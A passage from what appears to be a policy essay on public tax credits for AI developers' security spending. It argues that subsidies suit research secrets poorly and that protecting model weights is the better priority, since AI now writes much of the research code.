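The case for a credit is much weaker for research secrets, mainly because nobody knows whether their theft harms outsiders on balance, and an official can't set a sensible rate without knowing that. Suppose the theft of a training technique would cost the developer $2 billion. If it would also cost everyone else $3 billion, the corrective rate is 60 percent. If the stolen technique would instead make useful AI cheaper and leave outsiders $1 billion better off, the right subsidy is zero, because the developer already has more reason to guard its secret than is best for society.

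A credit would also not offset the main drawback of protecting secrets, which is slower research. If each dollar of security spending led to $9 of lost research, a 25 percent credit would lower the total cost by 2.5 percent. Developers already have a strong private motive to protect their secrets, because rivals are the most likely to profit from a leaked technique.

This could change as AI takes over more of the research. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI. Fewer people might then need to know how a model is made, which would make secrets easier to keep. But an intruder who took control of one of those models could read much of the code it works on, and a thief who copied its weights might use the model to rediscover many of the techniques.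 Protecting weights would then protect more of the secrets, which is another reason to spend public money on weights first.
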